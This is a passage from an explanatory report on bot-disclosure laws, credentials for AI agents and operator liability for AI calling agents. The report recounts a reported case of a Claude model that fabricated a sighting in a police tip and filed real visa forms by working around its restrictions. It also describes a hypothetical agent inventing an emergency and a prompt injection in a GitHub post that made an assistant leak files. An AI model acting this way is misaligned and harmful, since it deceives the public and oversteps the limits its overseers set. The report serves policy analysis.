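Companies have a strong commercial reason not to disclose that a caller is a bot. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who had been told were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

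The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call. Companies therefore have good reason to wait until the customer is nearly persuaded, so it matters when a law requires disclosure. The EU requires it no later than the first interaction. Maine's law and AB 1609 require it to be clear and conspicuous but don't say when it must come.

The loss was also smaller among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used it now, so an experiment from 2019 may overstate today's effect. But in a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would still rather wait at least a minute for a human than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey measured stated preferences, which may not match what people buy.

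A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 sales calls, each sale earns $200, and the agent makes ten sales if it hides what it is but only two if it discloses this. Hiding it earns the company an extra $1,600. With a penalty of $2,500 per violation, the result depends on how a court counts violations:

| What counts as a violation | Total penalty | Chance of a penalty at which hiding stops paying |
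|---|---|---|
| Each call | $2,500,000 | 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,600 |
| The whole campaign | $2,500 | 64% |

The sales figures are invented, apart from the 80% drop. If each call counts as a violation, even a very small chance of enforcement should be enough to make a profit-seeking company disclose, but if the whole campaign counts as one violation, the company can treat the penalty as a business expense. AB 1609 has no rule for counting violations, and a single $10,000 penalty would be at most 0.002% of a covered company's annual revenue. After seven years without a known BOT Act case, companies may also have come to expect no penalty at all.

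### Honest bots and dishonest ones

The most common objection to these laws is that only honest companies will disclose. The Assembly committee accepted that bad actors probably wouldn't comply, but argued that disclosures by everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful.

People who often hear "I'm an AI assistant" at the start of calls may also assume that a caller who doesn't say this is human. That would help a fraudster using a clone of a relative's voice. Caller names carry a similar risk.

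A fraudster can also comply with a disclosure law and still lie about who the bot represents, for example by having it say, "I'm an AI assistant calling from your bank." As real banks use more AI agents, the disclosure could make such a call sound more official.

The case for penalties is stronger. Under a law like Maine's, a prosecutor who has a recording without a disclosure still has to show that the voice was synthetic, that it could mislead a reasonable consumer, and who was using it, but doesn't have to prove that the operator planned a fraud. The FCC similarly pursued Lingo for false attestations without having to show that the company knew about the Biden hoax. The BOT Act lacks this advantage because it requires a prosecutor to prove an intent to deceive.

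Like robocall fines, these penalties work best against established companies. A clear rule helps these companies, partly because it stops less scrupulous competitors from gaining sales by hiding their AI. The rule does much less to stop anonymous fraud. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review article on the BOT Act, questions whether transparency rules alone will be enough in the long term.

### The free speech objection

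The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has objected to bot disclosure requirements on this ground since California debated the BOT Act. It argues, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports, that many bots are simply an outlet for their human creators. In 2025 it told California legislators that requiring every chatbot to disclose that it is a bot, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and violate the First Amendment.

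The Assembly committee called both claims debatable. It noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they usually restrict speech less than other rules would. AB 410 would have let a bot talk about anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. The committee also thought that in nearly any setting where people could be mistaken about whether they are talking to a human, they have an important interest in knowing.

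The committee also argued that an AI model's output has a weaker link to a human speaker than a scripted bot's, because the model composes answers that nobody wrote in advance, while a scripted bot repeats what its programmer chose to say. Justice Amy Coney Barrett made a similar point about automated moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media, but only in a separate opinion. The committee also admitted that someone could shape an AI's output closely enough for it to count as their own speech.

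The BOT Act's narrow conditions make it easier to defend in court, because the government has more freedom to punish deceptive advertising than to regulate ordinary conversation, but they also make it nearly useless against AI agents that phone people. A disclosure duty limited to sales and customer service calls, like AB 1609's, avoids much of the constitutional risk without requiring proof of deceit. A duty covering political calls is harder to defend, because a campaign could argue that an AI voice reading its script is plainly the campaign's own speech, and courts protect political speech most strongly. Yet the voters who heard the cloned Biden voice had at least as much reason to want a disclosure as any customer.

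## Credentials proposed for AI agents

When a disclosure law makes a bot say that it is AI, the listener still can't tell who runs it. Agent credentials could provide that information. They are signed statements about an AI agent that others can check, and they can cover who runs the agent or what it may do. Researchers and companies have proposed several kinds since 2024, mostly for agents that deal with websites and other software rather than with people.

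| Design | What someone signs | Who vouches | What the recipient checks | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier and card | A label for one agent, with facts about it | Usually the company that runs the agent | The signature, and that the label belongs to this agent | That the caller is software, which model it uses, and sometimes who is responsible for it |
| Delegation token | Permission for an agent to do certain things | The person or company giving permission, and whoever checked their identity | Issuer, scope, expiry and revocation | Which person or company is behind the agent, and on whose instructions it acts |
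| Decentralized identifier with verifiable credentials | Claims about an agent or its owner | Any issuer the recipient trusts | The issuer's signature, and the agent's control of its key | Whatever the claims cover |
| Signed web request | A bot's request to a website | The bot's operator | The signature, using a key the operator publishes | Which operator sent the bot |
| Hardware attestation | A digest of the software on a machine | The maker of the chip | The digest, against that of an approved version | Which software is running, and possibly which model |

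None of the five can establish what the caller intends.

### Identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier is a label for one running agent, like an aircraft's tail number. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose one for each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. If two people used the same chatbot, their sessions would have separate IDs, because an attacker might hijack one and not the other. The company that runs the system would attach information to each ID, such as documentation, past incidents, and links to any agents the instance created.

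*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the attached information an agent card. The card could also include the agent's goals, the tools it can use, and the names of its user and developer. The paper suggests collecting more information for riskier activities and letting different people see different parts of it.

The ID has to belong to the agent that presents it. An attacker could change an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to another agent. The 2024 paper on IDs suggests an encrypted connection against the first attack and a digital signature against the second. To stop the third, the company could bind the ID cryptographically to everything the agent sends.

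That paper deliberately leaves aside whether the recipient should trust the company and whether the information is accurate, but phone attestations have failed on both points. A company that writes its own agent's card is in the same position as a phone provider that rates how well it knows a caller. Even an honest company can get the card wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's documentation.

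Signed cards already exist in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different companies use to communicate. The signature shows who made the claims on a card, but not whether they are true. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security analysis of A2A in which an agent with a valid identity could exaggerate its abilities and attract most of the work. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram) is therefore too optimistic in arguing that signing prevents a malicious agent from claiming skills it doesn't have.

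Paying an outside certifier doesn't necessarily help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. In 2009 Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A lax certifier is most useful to companies that need to look better than they are. This may also partly explain why the phone providers that sign the most robocalls give nearly all their calls an A.

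IDs could be more useful for investigations. In a scenario from Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper on IDs, a fraudster's agent creates several others to make scam calls. The phone company records each agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and its user. The police could also trace internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues expect IDs mainly to save time. A fraudster could avoid being traced by ID by running an agent without one, unless phone companies refused to serve such agents.

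Some registries would name a responsible person from the start. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each public record must include the model, its version and the human operator linked to it. A restaurant would learn more from a similar record for a calling agent than from an attestation level, provided someone checked the operator's name and the agent could prove the record was its own.

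### How a clinic could delegate a task

A delegation token shows who gave an agent its instructions and what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes tokens based on the web standards OAuth and OpenID Connect. People already use these standards to log in to one service with an account from another, or to let a calendar app read their flight bookings.

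Suppose the Columbus clinic wants an AI agent to book and move appointments, and the agent contacts a patient whose phone can check credentials. Phones can't generally do this today, but the design would work like this:

1. The clinic logs in to an identity provider, a company that has checked who it is, and gets a signed ID token.
2. The clinic registers the agent with the identity provider. The agent has its own private key and gets its own ID token.
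3. The clinic signs a delegation token that gives the agent permission for five minutes.
4. The agent sends the three tokens to the patient's phone.

A simplified delegation token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://columbus-clinic.example",
  "act": "booking-agent-41",
  "scope": ["appointment.book", "appointment.move"],
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "exp": 1796137500,
  "clinic_token": "9f2c61d0",
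  "agent_token": "b71e08a4",
  "revocation": "https://columbus-clinic.example/revoked"
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer and "act" the agent acting for it. The two token fields contain digests that tie the permission to this clinic and this agent. The phone then makes five checks:

- **Issuer:** It verifies the clinic's signature and the identity provider's signature on the clinic's ID token. The provider must be on the phone's list of trusted providers.
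- **Holder:** It sends the agent a random number to sign with its private key. Someone who has only copied the tokens can't do this.
- **Scope:** It compares the agent's request with the permission. Moving an appointment is allowed, but taking a payment isn't.
- **Expiry:** It rejects the token after 10:05, five minutes after the clinic issued it.
- **Revocation:** It looks up the last address in the token to see whether the clinic has withdrawn its permission.

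This improves on a phone signature because the clinic itself signs, so the patient's phone doesn't have to rely on a phone company's judgment of its customer. The patient also learns that the caller is software, which organization it represents and what that organization has authorized. Delegate certificates for phone numbers similarly pass authority from one company to another, but they cover only the right to display a number.

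The scope check is weaker in a conversation than on a website. If an agent without permission to cancel appointments tries to cancel one, the clinic's booking software can refuse. South and colleagues recommend such fixed limits, which hold even when someone tricks the agent. But if the agent asks the patient for a credit card number, no software checks the request before the patient answers. The phone could display "may book and move appointments only", but the patient would have to notice that the request went beyond that.

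Permission can also pass through several agents, as when the clinic's agent asks a calling service's agent to phone the patient. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires the recipient to check every link in the chain and prohibits agents from passing on more authority than they have. If the clinic's agent may book and move appointments, it can let the calling service only move them, and the calling service can't add the power to cancel. The proposal also recommends time limits and allows a maximum chain length.

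The recipient still depends on the identity provider's vetting, just as a phone company depends on the checks behind an SPC token. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) attributes many of the risks from AI agents to "failures of trust governance" rather than to token formats or encryption. It mentions manual lists of approved parties, unsigned information and weak revocation. The phone system's admission checks had much the same weakness.

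Agent software has already repeated one of those mistakes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a registration method in a widely used protocol for connecting agents to online tools. Any program could register and get credentials without a link to a real developer or company. A service could recognize the program when it returned but had no one to hold responsible.

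### Identifiers that nobody assigns

A decentralized identifier (DID) is one that its owner creates from a public key instead of getting it from a registrar. Anyone can use the DID to look up a document containing the key, often on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. The owner proves control of the DID by signing with the matching private key.

Creating a DID proves nothing about the owner, so others add verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about it. A medical board could sign a credential for the Columbus clinic, and the clinic could sign one for its agent. The agent could show a patient that it works for a licensed clinic without revealing everything else in its credentials. It also wouldn't need to rely on one identity provider that could log its contacts. South and colleagues see the privacy benefit but point out that ordinary login systems have better-tested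 ways of renewing and revoking tokens. They expect many services to combine the two approaches.

Xu and colleagues add a test of an agent's current condition. Before working with another agent, a program sends it a challenge to check, for example, whether it still has the right context for a task. In trials on a test blockchain, the system responded within seconds and fees stayed below one US dollar. A fee near that level would be trivial for a contract negotiation but expensive for a clinic that had to pay it on each of 200 reminder calls.

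The security argument for this system assumes that issuers grant credentials correctly. Lingo's false attestations broke that assumption for phone calls. A fraudster can create any number of DIDs, so the recipient needs a reason to trust the issuer. The system also has no central registrar, which would be the obvious body to remove dishonest issuers.

### Bots that sign their web requests

Websites have long recognized bots by a line of text that the bot sends about itself, which any other bot can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces this with a signature:

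1. The bot's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request and includes the directory's address.
3. The website fetches the key and verifies the signature.

The format comes from an IETF draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). According to *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic*, a blog post by the company Braincap, the directory is signed so that nobody else can pass off a copy as their own.

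Signatures on web requests are less likely to be lost in transit than signatures on calls, because a bot usually connects to a site over an encrypted link rather than through a series of carriers that might use older equipment. The bot's operator also signs the requests itself, so no phone company has to guess whether its customer is honest.

Someone who obtained a signed request might be able to reuse it until the signature expires, as with a copied PASSporT. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and sells tools for blocking bots, recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website, Cloudflare doesn't check the one-time codes that would reveal a repeated request. But an encrypted web request is much harder to obtain than a PASSporT, which every carrier on a call's route can read.

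A valid signature shows that the sender controls a key published on a particular website, but not that a reputable company owns the site. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a format operators can use to publish more about themselves, including a bot's purpose and how many requests to expect. This information is useful for planning server capacity, but it is also self-reported.

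The company that signs may also not be the party giving the instructions. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a company's own bot from an agent that browses for an end user, for example to find a flight to New York. When the agent's company signs the request, the signature carries no information about the traveler. An A-level attestation on an AI service's call likewise carries no information about the user who requested the call. Cloudflare's public directory labels a bot's access "direct" if the operator controls the bot and "intermediary" if end users can control it, but no attestation level makes that distinction.

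### Checking the software that is running

In hardware attestation, a chip computes a digest of a machine's software and signs the digest with a key stored in the chip. The recipient compares the digest with that of an approved version. If the chip is sound, the operator can't change the measured software without changing the digest, so attestation is stronger evidence than the operator's promise about which software it uses.

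Hardware attestation works only for the software that the chip measures. Data centers already use a related system called SPIFFE, which checks the properties of a running program before issuing it a short-lived identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the content". *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPIFFE doesn't show which AI model is running. An operator could build a good reputation for an agent and then replace the model without changing the agent's identifier.

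One proposal ties an agent's identifier to a digest of its model and compares the agent's behavior with earlier measurements. The comparison could be difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary variation might also let through a similar but malicious model.

Knowing which model is making a phone call wouldn't do much to verify who is calling, because an operator can tell an approved model to pose as a bank without changing the model's digest.

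The OpenID Foundation recommends a simpler use of secure chips, which is to store agents' private keys where other software can't copy them. This would help with several designs by making it harder for someone to sign in another company's name, as may have happened on some traced phone calls.

### Standards and use in 2026

Standards bodies are still working out basic questions about agent identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper about agents inside companies. It asks which facts an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes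 a related demonstration project as still planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the US government now often writes "SI" for AI) announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments without a deadline.

The IETF's work on signed web requests is further along but late. Its working group was due to submit its main standards for approval by 30 April 2026. But the group's first version of the protocol draft is dated 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Companies such as Cloudflare haven't waited for the final standard.

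The OpenID Foundation found in a white paper that existing login standards work well when one company controls both the agent and the tools it uses, but less well when an agent deals with another organization or passes a task to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed standards and proposals from several bodies and found none that covered an agent's identity from registration to accountability for its actions. Checking permission across several agents was one of the largest gaps.

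Many companies don't use even the standards that already exist. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen insurers' agents make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters, so no one can tell from the records whether a person or an agent decided. They have also seen companies store agent tokens that stay valid for four months. The Foundation thinks most tokens should expire within minutes, because a thief can use a stolen token until it expires.

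These practices concern access to computer systems, so the figures don't measure how many calling agents could identify themselves to the public. But they suggest that many companies would have to sort out their internal records before they could issue reliable credentials to outsiders.

Adoption could also stall because most schemes are voluntary. The 2024 paper on IDs recommends limited experiments and would let agents without IDs use services, given the costs and privacy risks. That is sensible for a new technology, but it recreates the problem of unsigned calls, because a missing credential is weak evidence of dishonesty while many honest agents don't have one.

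Chan and colleagues point out that encrypted connections became normal on the web without a central authority enforcing them, because browsers and search engines favored sites that used them and a free service issued certificates automatically. Websites could similarly encourage bots to sign their requests by allowing more requests from those that do. This approach is harder to apply to phone calls, because a website can slow down a bot and let it try again, but a patient who doesn't answer an unverified call may miss an appointment.

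### What a person answering the phone can check

Ordinary phones don't appear to check agent credentials for calls or messages. None of the marks that phones show today is an agent credential, including checkmarks, caller names and Australia's label for unverified texts.

The closest design for phone calls, by Pothapala and colleagues, identifies organizations rather than AI agents. If a caller claims to be from a bank, the recipient's phone sends the caller a random number. The caller returns a signature that covers this number, the time and the line carrying the call. The phone then looks up the bank in a public registry and makes eleven checks, including whether the credential's issuer is genuine, whether the caller holds the right key, and whether the bank has authorized that phone line. If the phone can't find out whether the bank has revoked the credential, it shows the status as unknown.

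Unlike STIR/SHAKEN, this lets the recipient's phone verify the organization directly, even if no carrier on the route takes part. Carriers can also add evidence about the route, which helps even when only some of them do. In a simulation where a quarter of carriers participated, the system caught 20.6% of cases in which someone changed the caller's number along the way, compared with 0.1% for a system that needs every carrier. The 0.1% is about what one would expect on a route with five carriers, since the chance that all five participate is 0.25⁵.

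The prototype passed all 27 of its automated tests, but these ran on a simulated registry, not on real calls. Someone would also have to decide which organizations the registry should list. A fraudulent company that got listed would pass every check under its own name, and a genuine bank's credential would be valid whether an employee or an AI agent was speaking.

People can already use a slower method that needs no new technology. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) recommends checking a request through a contact method the person already has, never through a number or link the caller provides. The patient could hang up and phone the clinic on the number printed on an old appointment card. For large payments, the paper recommends that two people separately check and approve the request. A restaurant could also phone a regular customer to confirm a booking made by an AI agent, though the call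 would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Even a perfect credential wouldn't make an agent's requests safe. In May 2025, researchers showed that instructions hidden in a public post on the software site GitHub could take over an AI assistant and make it leak a user's private files. The assistant had permission to read those files, so checking its credentials would not have revealed the attack. Someone could hijack a clinic's genuine agent in the same way.

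### Proving that someone is human

The opposite approach is to give credentials to people instead of AI agents. With a personhood credential, an issuer confirms that someone is a real person who hasn't already registered. That person can then prove to others that they are human without giving their name. This approach doesn't require bots to label themselves, so a dishonest bot can't get around it by staying silent.

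Limiting each human to one account is most useful where one person could pretend to be many. Chan and colleagues (2025) mention a fraudster who made millions of dollars by uploading synthetic music to Spotify and streaming it through fake accounts. That limit would have made the fraud much harder. Puzzles designed to tell humans from bots once helped against such schemes, but AI can increasingly solve them.

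A strict humans-only rule would also shut out agents that people want or need, including those used by people who can't easily make a call themselves. South and colleagues suggest linking the agent to a verified human instead. The restaurant could then learn that a real person was behind a booking without learning who. It could also limit each person to one table an evening, which would stop someone from using a hundred agents to reserve every table. But if the diner didn't turn up, the restaurant couldn't tell from an anonymous credential whom to charge.

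A trusted intermediary could hold the name behind a credential and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. Chan and colleagues consider this for agents' operators, but warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. A leak or an overreaching government could expose the names. If services came to expect the credential, they would treat people who couldn't or wouldn't register as bots.

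People can also lend or sell their credentials. An anonymous owner has less to lose by doing so than a named one, whose reputation could suffer lasting damage if the borrower misbehaves. On a phone call, the credential would show at most that a human had registered the key, and that person could still use a cloned voice for the call. The workers who place some of Muse's calls could get a credential honestly, and so could anyone who makes live scam calls.

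## Making an operator answer for an agent's calls and messages

A credential can identify an AI agent's operator, but to stop a fraud or compensate people for a mistake, someone must also be able to cut the operator off or make it pay. Several companies handle each call an agent makes, and they differ in how much they know and what they can do.

### The companies behind an agent's call

Suppose the Columbus clinic uses an AI agent to make its reminder calls. A model developer sells access to the AI model that writes what the agent says. A voice-agent platform combines the model with speech software and a phone connection, and rents the agent to the clinic, the operator. A number supplier provides the phone numbers, and an originating provider signs the calls.

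| Company | What it knows | What it earns | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The platform's account and, if the model runs on its servers, the text of each conversation | Fees for using the model | The platform's access to the model, or conversations that break its rules |
| Voice-agent platform | The operator's account, its instructions to the agent, the numbers it calls and usually the recordings | Fees per minute or per month | One operator's calls, without affecting other customers |
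| Operator | Why it is calling, and whether people agreed to it | Bookings, sales or lower staff costs | Its own calls |
| Number supplier | Which customer holds each number, often the platform | Rent for the numbers | The use of a number |
| Originating provider | The platform's account, and the numbers, times and lengths of the calls | Fees for carrying calls | Calls from one number, or all of the platform's calls |

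The platform is in the best position to act, because it can see what the agent is supposed to say and can cut off one customer without cutting off the rest. The FCC's rules require the originating provider to vet its direct customer, which here is the platform, but a platform that only buys phone service may have no such duty toward its own customers. Like phone companies, it also earns money from every call, so it has the same reason not to examine its customers closely.

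One company can fill several of these roles. When a diner uses Muse to call a restaurant, Meta supplies the agent and the calling service, and it isn't obvious whether Meta or the diner is the operator. The diner decides what to ask for, while Meta decides how the agent goes about it. It seems fair for the diner to answer for a missed reservation, and for Meta to answer if the agent invents a medical emergency to get the table.

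### The same platform, rented twice

A fraudster could rent the same platform as the clinic. In this invented example, both make their calls in the same week.

| Stage | The clinic | The fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Gives its own name, tax number and bank card | Gives the name of a month-old company and a prepaid card |
| Getting numbers | Rents one Columbus number | Rents 20 Columbus numbers |
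| Instructing the agent | Confirm tomorrow's appointments | Say the clinic has an unpaid bill, and take a card payment |
| Choosing whom to call | Uploads its patients' numbers | Uploads a purchased list of local numbers |
| Signing | The provider knows the platform and has confirmed its right to the number, so it gives an A | The provider gives an A for the same reason |
| After a complaint | The platform's records lead to an office in Columbus | The platform's records lead to a company with no office |

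The provider has the same knowledge gap when it signs, because it knows the platform but neither of the platform's customers. Both A-level attestations are still correct, as they were with the patient management platform. The platform has a similar gap, since it knows each account but not necessarily the person behind it.

Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of whoever controls it, much as a license plate connects a car to a driver. This requires checking the controller's identity and linking it to the agent. The linking is easy for the platform, which already knows which account started each call. But a fraudster can pass the identity check by showing real documents for a company that exists only on paper.

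The platform can also compare the organization the agent claims to represent with the name on the account, which phone companies can't do. In the fraudster's case they don't match. The mismatch could be innocent, because clinics do hire billing companies, so the platform could phone the clinic and ask whether it hired the account holder before allowing the calls.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

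An agent can deceive people even when its operator doesn't intend fraud. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company had assigned it "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

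The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, and the full delay was 81 days.

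The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Officials haven't explained why it was marked that way. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the police as saying that their safeguards limited the impact but didn't make the incident less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but here the outcome depended on a filter that Anthropic did not control.

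Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude models had also sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice websites failed to load. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", its term for a model working around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model had no instruction against submitting the form.

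Anthropic says it is changing its training, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. Cross reports that a White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after it found the tip, while American phone companies get 24 hours to answer a traceback request. But a traceback starts after someone notices a suspicious call, and nobody noticed the tip for 72 days.

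### What a credential would have changed

Anthropic developed the model and ran the test, so there was no chain of companies to trace. If the company's software had signed its web requests and the police website had checked signatures, the site could have refused the form or stored Anthropic's name with the tip. The police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning, but only if someone had looked at a tip marked as spam or the site had an alert for forms submitted by bots.

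A list of permissions might have stopped the tip from going out, though a signature would not have prevented the model from making up a sighting. Anthropic's instructions named the actions that were off limits, and nobody had thought to include forms. A delegation token instead names what an agent may do. If the software that sent the model's requests had enforced a list that allowed only reading pages, the tip would not have left Anthropic's systems. This would have worked without help from the police, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks the test was meant to include.

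It makes more sense to put the burden on companies that run agents than to check the identity of everyone who submits a tip, because many witnesses will talk to the police only if they can stay anonymous.

### Ways to attach responsibility

The main options would affect the fraudster and the clinic differently.

| Measure | Effect on the fraudster | Cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by platforms | Has to find a convincing company to hide behind | Some paperwork |
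| A public register of operators | Can't easily use the clinic's name, but can register another | Paperwork and a public entry |
| A deposit | Loses money if someone catches the fraud in time | Money it can't use for anything else |
| Liability for the operator | Little, if nobody can find the fraudster | Damages for honest mistakes |
| Liability for the platform | Fewer platforms will take the risk of serving it | Higher prices, and more questions |
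| Refusal of traffic by phone companies | Has to move to another platform | Loses service along with the platform's other customers |
| Fast revocation | Makes fewer calls before it loses access | May lose service by mistake |

Vetting is the natural place to start because the other measures depend on knowing the operator's name. Some companies already sell it. Otsuka and colleagues describe Vouched's "Know Your Agent" service, which applies bank-style customer checks to autonomous software. Vetting is weakest against someone who pays a stranger to open the account, so the platform also has to watch what the agent does afterwards.

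### Registers of text-message senders

Australia's rules for text messages provide some evidence on public registers. A business there can put a name such as "AusPost" at the top of a text instead of a number, and since July phone companies have had to label unregistered names "Unverified". The telecoms regulator, ACMA (2025), requires phone companies to verify that a customer has a clear and legitimate reason to use a name, for example because it matches the customer's business name or trademark.

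This check did not catch the fraudster's calls because a phone attestation covers the number, not the name. A similar register for AI agents could require the platform to confirm that an account is allowed to contact people on the clinic's behalf.

Businesses had registered more than 17,000 names before the start date, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). The regulator labels unregistered names rather than blocking them while the register grows, and it has set no deadline for joining. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) says that an "Unverified" text may be a scam or come from a legitimate business that hasn't registered yet. As with unsigned calls, the label will become more informative as more honest senders join.

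The register also has a large gap because only sender names need registration. A text from an ordinary phone number, Australian or foreign, gets no warning, as Smstools' *SMS Regulations Australia* explains to the company's customers. A fraudster can therefore text from a number and put the bank's name in the message. The register helps by protecting the field where people look for the sender, but it doesn't identify everyone who sends texts.

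It is too early to say whether the register has reduced fraud, and no results for the months since July appear to be available. The published figures are useful mainly as a baseline. Phone companies blocked more than 45.2 million scam texts from January to March 2026, according to ACMA (2026), and Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text scams in 2025. Pothapala and colleagues cite total scam losses of A$2.18 billion that year. If the two figures are comparable, text scams accounted for less than 1% of losses, and even a very successful register might barely change the total.

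American mobile carriers run a private scheme for businesses that use software to text from ordinary ten-digit numbers. A business registers itself, normally with its tax number, and then registers each "campaign" with its purpose and sample messages. The carriers block unregistered texts or charge more for them. Registering a purpose goes further than call signing. But sample messages describe a clinic's standard reminders much better than the replies an agent composes itself.

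The American results are not encouraging, though they are hard to interpret. The number of robotexts more than doubled between 2021 and the end of 2023, while carriers were phasing in the scheme. That total includes legal texts and texts from ordinary SIM cards, which the scheme doesn't cover. Registration may have reduced fraud in the traffic it covers while fraudsters used other routes.

### Deposits

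A deposit gives the authorities money to take when the operator disappears. The FCC had no such deposit in most of its robocall cases. The amount is hard to set because it has to matter to a fraudster without driving away a small business.

Suppose every operator has to deposit $50,000, and tying up that money costs 5% a year, or $2,500. A clinic that makes 50,000 calls a year in effect pays 5 cents a call, while a repair shop that makes 500 calls pays $5 a call. If the deposit is instead $1 for each call an operator plans to make in a year, both pay 5 cents a call. A fraudster who plans a million calls would have to deposit $1 million.

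A proportional deposit also removes the reason to divide calls among many accounts, because the total stays the same. An exemption for small operators would restore it. If accounts with up to 10,000 calls a year needed no deposit, the fraudster could open 100 of them. The platform would have to notice that the accounts had the same owner, so even a well-designed deposit depends on vetting.

### Who should be liable

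Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. They are right about rules written specifically for agents, but ordinary law still applies to operators. If the clinic's agent calls a mobile phone without consent, the patient can claim $500 under the robocall law, regardless of who built the software.

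Responsibility is less clear when an agent goes beyond its instructions, for example by telling a clinic's patient that a treatment is free. The clinic should probably answer to the patient, who can't know what the instructions were. The clinic chose to let software speak for it, and it can restrict the agent's tasks or buy insurance. If an update by the platform caused the same false promise at a hundred clinics, the clinics should be able to recover their losses from it.

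Operator liability does almost nothing to deter fraudsters, because they can't be found or can't pay. The best argument for making platforms liable too is that they can be found, can pay and have a business to protect. But a platform that had to pay for every harmful call might refuse new or unusual customers, and one that was liable only for fraud it knew about would have a reason not to look for it. The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule takes a middle course by making companies that substantially assist illegal telemarketing liable if they know about it or consciously avoid knowing.

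Lingo's tick-box form shows why that second condition is necessary. A platform could collect a similar promise from every customer and then claim that it did not know what they were doing. That claim would be less convincing from a platform than from a phone company, because the platform stores the agent's instructions and may have recordings of the calls.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will soon test heavier duties on intermediaries. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with penalties of up to A$50 million per violation, as Pothapala and colleagues describe. Most of the duties don't start until 31 March 2027, and it isn't clear that they will cover a company that only rents out voice agents. Under existing rules against mobile number fraud, Lycamobile has paid a much smaller penalty of A$376,200, ACMA reports.

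### Stopping the calls quickly

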